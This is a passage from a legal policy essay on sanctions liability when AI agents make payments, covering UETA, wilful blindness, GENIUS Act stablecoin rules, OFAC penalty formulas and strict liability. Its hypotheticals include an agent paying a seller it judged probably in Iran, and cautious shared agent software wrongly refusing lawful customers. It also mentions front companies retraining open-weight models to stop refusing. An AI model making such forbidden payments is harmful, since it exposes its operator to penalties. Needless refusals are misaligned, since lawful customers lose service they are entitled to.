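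Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody read the terms. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to records "without review or action by an individual". This definition covers software that acts on its own, as the wholesaler might argue its software did.

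UETA's official commentary treats a program as a tool and makes whoever uses it responsible for the results. It also says that AI might later let such programs act autonomously, and it leaves courts free to adapt the definition.

UETA is only an analogy, because it concerns agreements and does not allocate sanctions penalties. Traditional agency law fits less well, because it applies to agents who have consented to act for someone else, and Enzer and colleagues consider it an open question whether software can consent. OFAC can penalise the wholesaler without settling that question, because the wholesaler paid with its own money through a tool it had set up.

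### When ignorance becomes a crime

Criminal penalties still require wilfulness, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. A manager might therefore hope to avoid them if no human looked at the payee.

The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this defence. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that defendants are treated as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Negligence and recklessness do not meet this standard.

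Enzer and colleagues argue that the doctrine could apply to a company that deliberately avoids screening even though it knows its agent deals with poorly vetted sellers or in high-risk places. This is a prediction about how existing law would apply to agents.

An agent's logs could become important evidence. Suppose the wholesaler's agent wrote that a seller was probably in Iran and then paid anyway. If nobody had thought to read the logs, that would look like carelessness. If a manager learned that the logs were full of such warnings and switched off logging to avoid seeing more, that would look much more like wilful blindness. Prosecutors would still have to show that the manager knew such payments were illegal.

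### What stablecoin issuers must do

The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law on stablecoins, takes effect on 18 January 2027. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) sets out what the Act requires. A licensed issuer must be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions. It must also obey official orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, and run an effective sanctions programme that includes checking sanctions lists.

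The regulations that fill in these duties are only partly finished. On 21 October 2026 the OCC issued a final rule on matters such as reserves and redemption. The rule will probably cover most issuers, including the largest, according to WilmerHale's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule for Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The OCC left sanctions and money laundering to a separate rule that it will coordinate with the Treasury (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

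FinCEN and OFAC had proposed their own sanctions and money-laundering rule in April. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) says it would require compliance programmes comparable to those of traditional financial institutions, covering a token from its issue through later trading between other people. Mondaq's *Implementing the GENIUS Act* explains that the new duties would apply 12 months after the final rule is published. If the Treasury published it in December 2026, issuers would have until December 2027. Ordinary sanctions law already binds US issuers and would continue to do so during the delay.

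An issuer may be able to stop a payment without knowing who is making it. FinCEN and OFAC explain that many issuers deal directly with only a few large companies, such as exchanges, which pass the tokens on to everyone else. A separate proposal would require issuers to check the identities of only their direct customers. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that regulators provisionally rejected a broader "global" duty as unfeasible. The issuer may therefore never have checked the wholesaler or the seller of the drawings.

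The issuer can still freeze tokens once someone identifies a wallet. Enzer and colleagues report that the issuer Tether and US law enforcement froze about $344 million in tokens linked to Iran's central bank. But a freeze after the wholesaler has paid does not undo the wholesaler's violation. In August 2026 the Treasury proposed extending liability under the GENIUS Act to exchanges, according to Sanneh's *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (2026).

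### How OFAC calculates a penalty

OFAC's enforcement guidelines set a base penalty that depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the violator disclosed it voluntarily. OFAC usually calls a case egregious because the violator was wilful or reckless, or knew what was happening. For the wholesaler's $500 payment, the base penalties would be:

| | Disclosed voluntarily | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
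| Not egregious | $250 | $1,000 |
| Egregious | Up to $188,850 | Up to $377,700 |

If a case is not egregious and the violator disclosed it, the base penalty is half the transaction's value, up to a cap. If the violator did not disclose it, the base penalty follows a schedule that rises with the size of the payment: $1,000 for payments under $1,000, $10,000 for those from $1,000 to just under $10,000, and so on. In egregious cases, the base penalty is the statutory maximum, or half of that if the violator disclosed the case. When Exodus settled, the maximum under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation, or twice the transaction's value if that was higher.

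The Exodus case shows how much egregiousness matters. Its support staff had advised users to hide their location on 12 of the 254 occasions, and OFAC treated only those 12 as egregious. None of the 254 was voluntarily disclosed, so the base penalty was:

(12 × $377,700) + (242 × $1,000) = $4,774,400

The 12 egregious violations accounted for 95 percent of this amount. OFAC then accepted 35 percent less, citing mitigating factors and cooperation.

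The schedule could be harsh on agents that make many tiny payments. If an agent bought 1,000 files from a blocked seller at ten cents each, or $100 in total, the base penalty would be $50 with voluntary disclosure and $1 million without it. OFAC might well demand far less. ShapeShift's settlement came to about $44 for each of its 17,183 apparent violations, partly because the company had closed and had little money.

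OFAC used both formulas for non-egregious cases in Bank of America's 2026 settlement. The bank had 475 apparent violations, caused mostly by payments through blocked banks. OFAC counted 413 as undisclosed and 62 as voluntarily disclosed, according to Mr. Sanctions. It used the schedule for the undisclosed violations and half the transaction value for the disclosed ones.

The bank had disclosed 26 transactions for a blocked ship management company, totaling $146,543. Half of that is about $73,000. If the bank had not disclosed them and each had been of average size, the schedule would have set $10,000 for each, or $260,000 in total.

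The final settlement of $11,662,930 equalled the base penalty. The bank had given OFAC incomplete and sometimes late answers, and received no credit for cooperation or for fixing the problems. If it had voluntarily disclosed every violation, its base penalty could not have exceeded $7.4 million, half of the $14.8 million involved. The maximum would have been at least $179 million if every violation had been egregious and undisclosed. JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* (2025) reports that OFAC imposed the statutory maximum on GVA Capital, whose case was egregious and undisclosed.

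The brokerage TradeStation had a similar number of violations, 481, and settled for $1,110,661, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). Its voluntary disclosure of the violations may explain part of the difference from Bank of America, but the size of the transactions matters too.

In the bank's 2014 case, OFAC treated violations as egregious only from the date it could show that staff knew of the software fault. If a company discovers a fault in its agent and leaves the agent running, OFAC could treat later violations as egregious too.

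### What disclosure is worth

The wholesaler can expect a base penalty of $250 if it reports the $500 payment, and $1,000 if it stays silent and OFAC finds out. On these base penalties alone, silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. But OFAC could treat the case as egregious if the wholesaler deliberately conceals the payment. At a penalty of $377,700, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery would make silence more expensive. OFAC may also respond to a prompt report with only a letter.

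A company has to report a violation early to get credit for voluntary disclosure. In the 2014 case, Bank of America had identified most of the violations itself, but OFAC gave it no credit because they resembled others that OFAC already knew about. Under the guidelines, a company can also lose the credit if another bank blocks the payment and reports it. An agent that repeats a mistake might therefore lose its owner the chance of a reduced penalty within days. Enzer and colleagues recommend preparing a disclosure procedure before anything goes wrong.

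In the UK, OFSI halved Bank of Scotland's £320,000 penalty because the bank had voluntarily disclosed the breach, but the remaining £160,000 was still about twice the £77,383 that had passed through the account. Under the US formula for a voluntarily disclosed, non-egregious case, the base penalty would have been about £38,700.

OFSI changed its penalty discounts on 9 February 2026, according to WilmerHale's *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance and Enforcement Update* (2026). A firm can now get up to 30 percent off for disclosure and cooperation, 20 percent for giving a full account early and 20 percent for settling. The maximum disclosure discount alone would reduce a £320,000 penalty to £224,000, and all three discounts together would reduce it to £96,000.

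WilmerHale warns that the new system could discourage firms from reporting themselves. With the disclosure discount alone, a firm now gains by reporting only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 70 percent, up from 50 percent before. The other discounts can make up the difference, but a firm deciding whether to report cannot be sure of getting them.

### Why make a careful company pay?

Steven Shavell, an economist of law, gave the classic argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It concerns how often people do something risky as well as how carefully they do it. Say a company makes s purchases and gains B(s) from them. It spends x on checks for each purchase, which leaves an expected harm to others of h(x). The net benefit to society is:

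B(s) − s × (x + h(x))

Under strict liability, a company that pays for all the harm it causes chooses the best level of checking and the best number of purchases. Under negligence, a company that makes the required checks pays only for those checks, so it ignores the remaining harm and buys too often.

For example, suppose checking each new website costs 10 cents and still leaves an expected harm of 20 cents. A purchase that gains the company 15 cents before the cost of checking earns it 5 cents under negligence, but leaves society 15 cents worse off. Under strict liability, the company would not make the purchase. Agents can make far more purchases than a human buyer, so a small remaining risk adds up.

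The argument works only if the expected fine equals the harm. If authorities discover one violation in ten, the fine has to be ten times the harm. OFAC's base penalties depend on the payment's size, the violator's conduct and whether the violator disclosed the violation, so the expected fine would equal the harm only by coincidence. A company with few assets may also ignore a fine it could never pay.

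In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. If liability depends on intention and software has none, companies could escape liability by giving risky work to software. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge AI by objective standards and hold the people who deploy it responsible.

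Under civil sanctions law, a company is liable whether a clerk or a program makes the payment. The gap in liability is for offences that require a guilty state of mind, such as insider trading and criminal sanctions violations. Wilful blindness covers only part of that gap, since a company can deploy a dangerous agent without suspecting the danger.

### Lawful customers who get refused

Shavell's argument assumes that whoever decides on an activity receives its full benefit, but a bank receives only its fees. Suppose a lawful charity that works in Syria brings a bank $400 a year in fees. Extra checks on the charity's payments cost $300 a year, and mistakes the checks miss cost another $300 a year in expected fines. Under strict liability, the bank loses $200 a year on the account and closes it, even if the account is worth $10,000 to the charity. Under negligence, the bank could make the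 checks, avoid the fines and keep the customer.

Banks turn away whole groups of lawful customers, a practice known as de-risking. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) found that de-risking affected charities working abroad, small money-transfer firms and some foreign banks. It identified profitability as the main reason, and profitability depends partly on compliance costs. Strict liability is therefore probably part of the cause, but ending it would not make every small account profitable.

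Agents could make wrongful refusals a worse problem if thousands of companies use the same cautious software. A safe harbour, which exempts a company from penalties if it made certain checks, would protect more lawful customers. But it would bring back the weakness of a negligence standard, and a front company could learn the checks and prepare to pass them. A more modest approach is to keep strict liability, have regulators measure wrongful refusals, and require a quick human review for anyone an agent turns away.

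### Model, gate or firm

The firm is the best party to hold strictly liable. It decides whether to use an agent, how many payments to allow and how much to spend on ownership data, and it can pay a fine. A strict duty on the model would not be useful, because the model can act only on the information available to it, and a fine would not change its behavior.

The law could also require the firm to run an action gate, as the SEC's Market Access Rule does for stockbrokers. A regulator could then act on a missing or badly tested gate before any money reached a blocked person. Penalties for weak controls can be large even without strict liability for each payment. According to TRACE International's figures, Bank of America's money-laundering penalty in October 2026 was about a hundred times its sanctions settlement, though the two were for different conduct.

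Fines and gates do little to stop a firm that wants to break the law. If a front company runs the agent, it also controls the gate and can remove it. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, addresses this problem. It argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, and that the law should place duties on the agents themselves without necessarily giving them rights.

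For sanctions, such an agent could refuse when its user admits that a payment is for a blocked person or asks for help hiding that person's involvement. It could not detect a hidden owner whom nobody had mentioned. The protection would also be weaker for open-weight models, because a front company could retrain its own copy to stop refusing.
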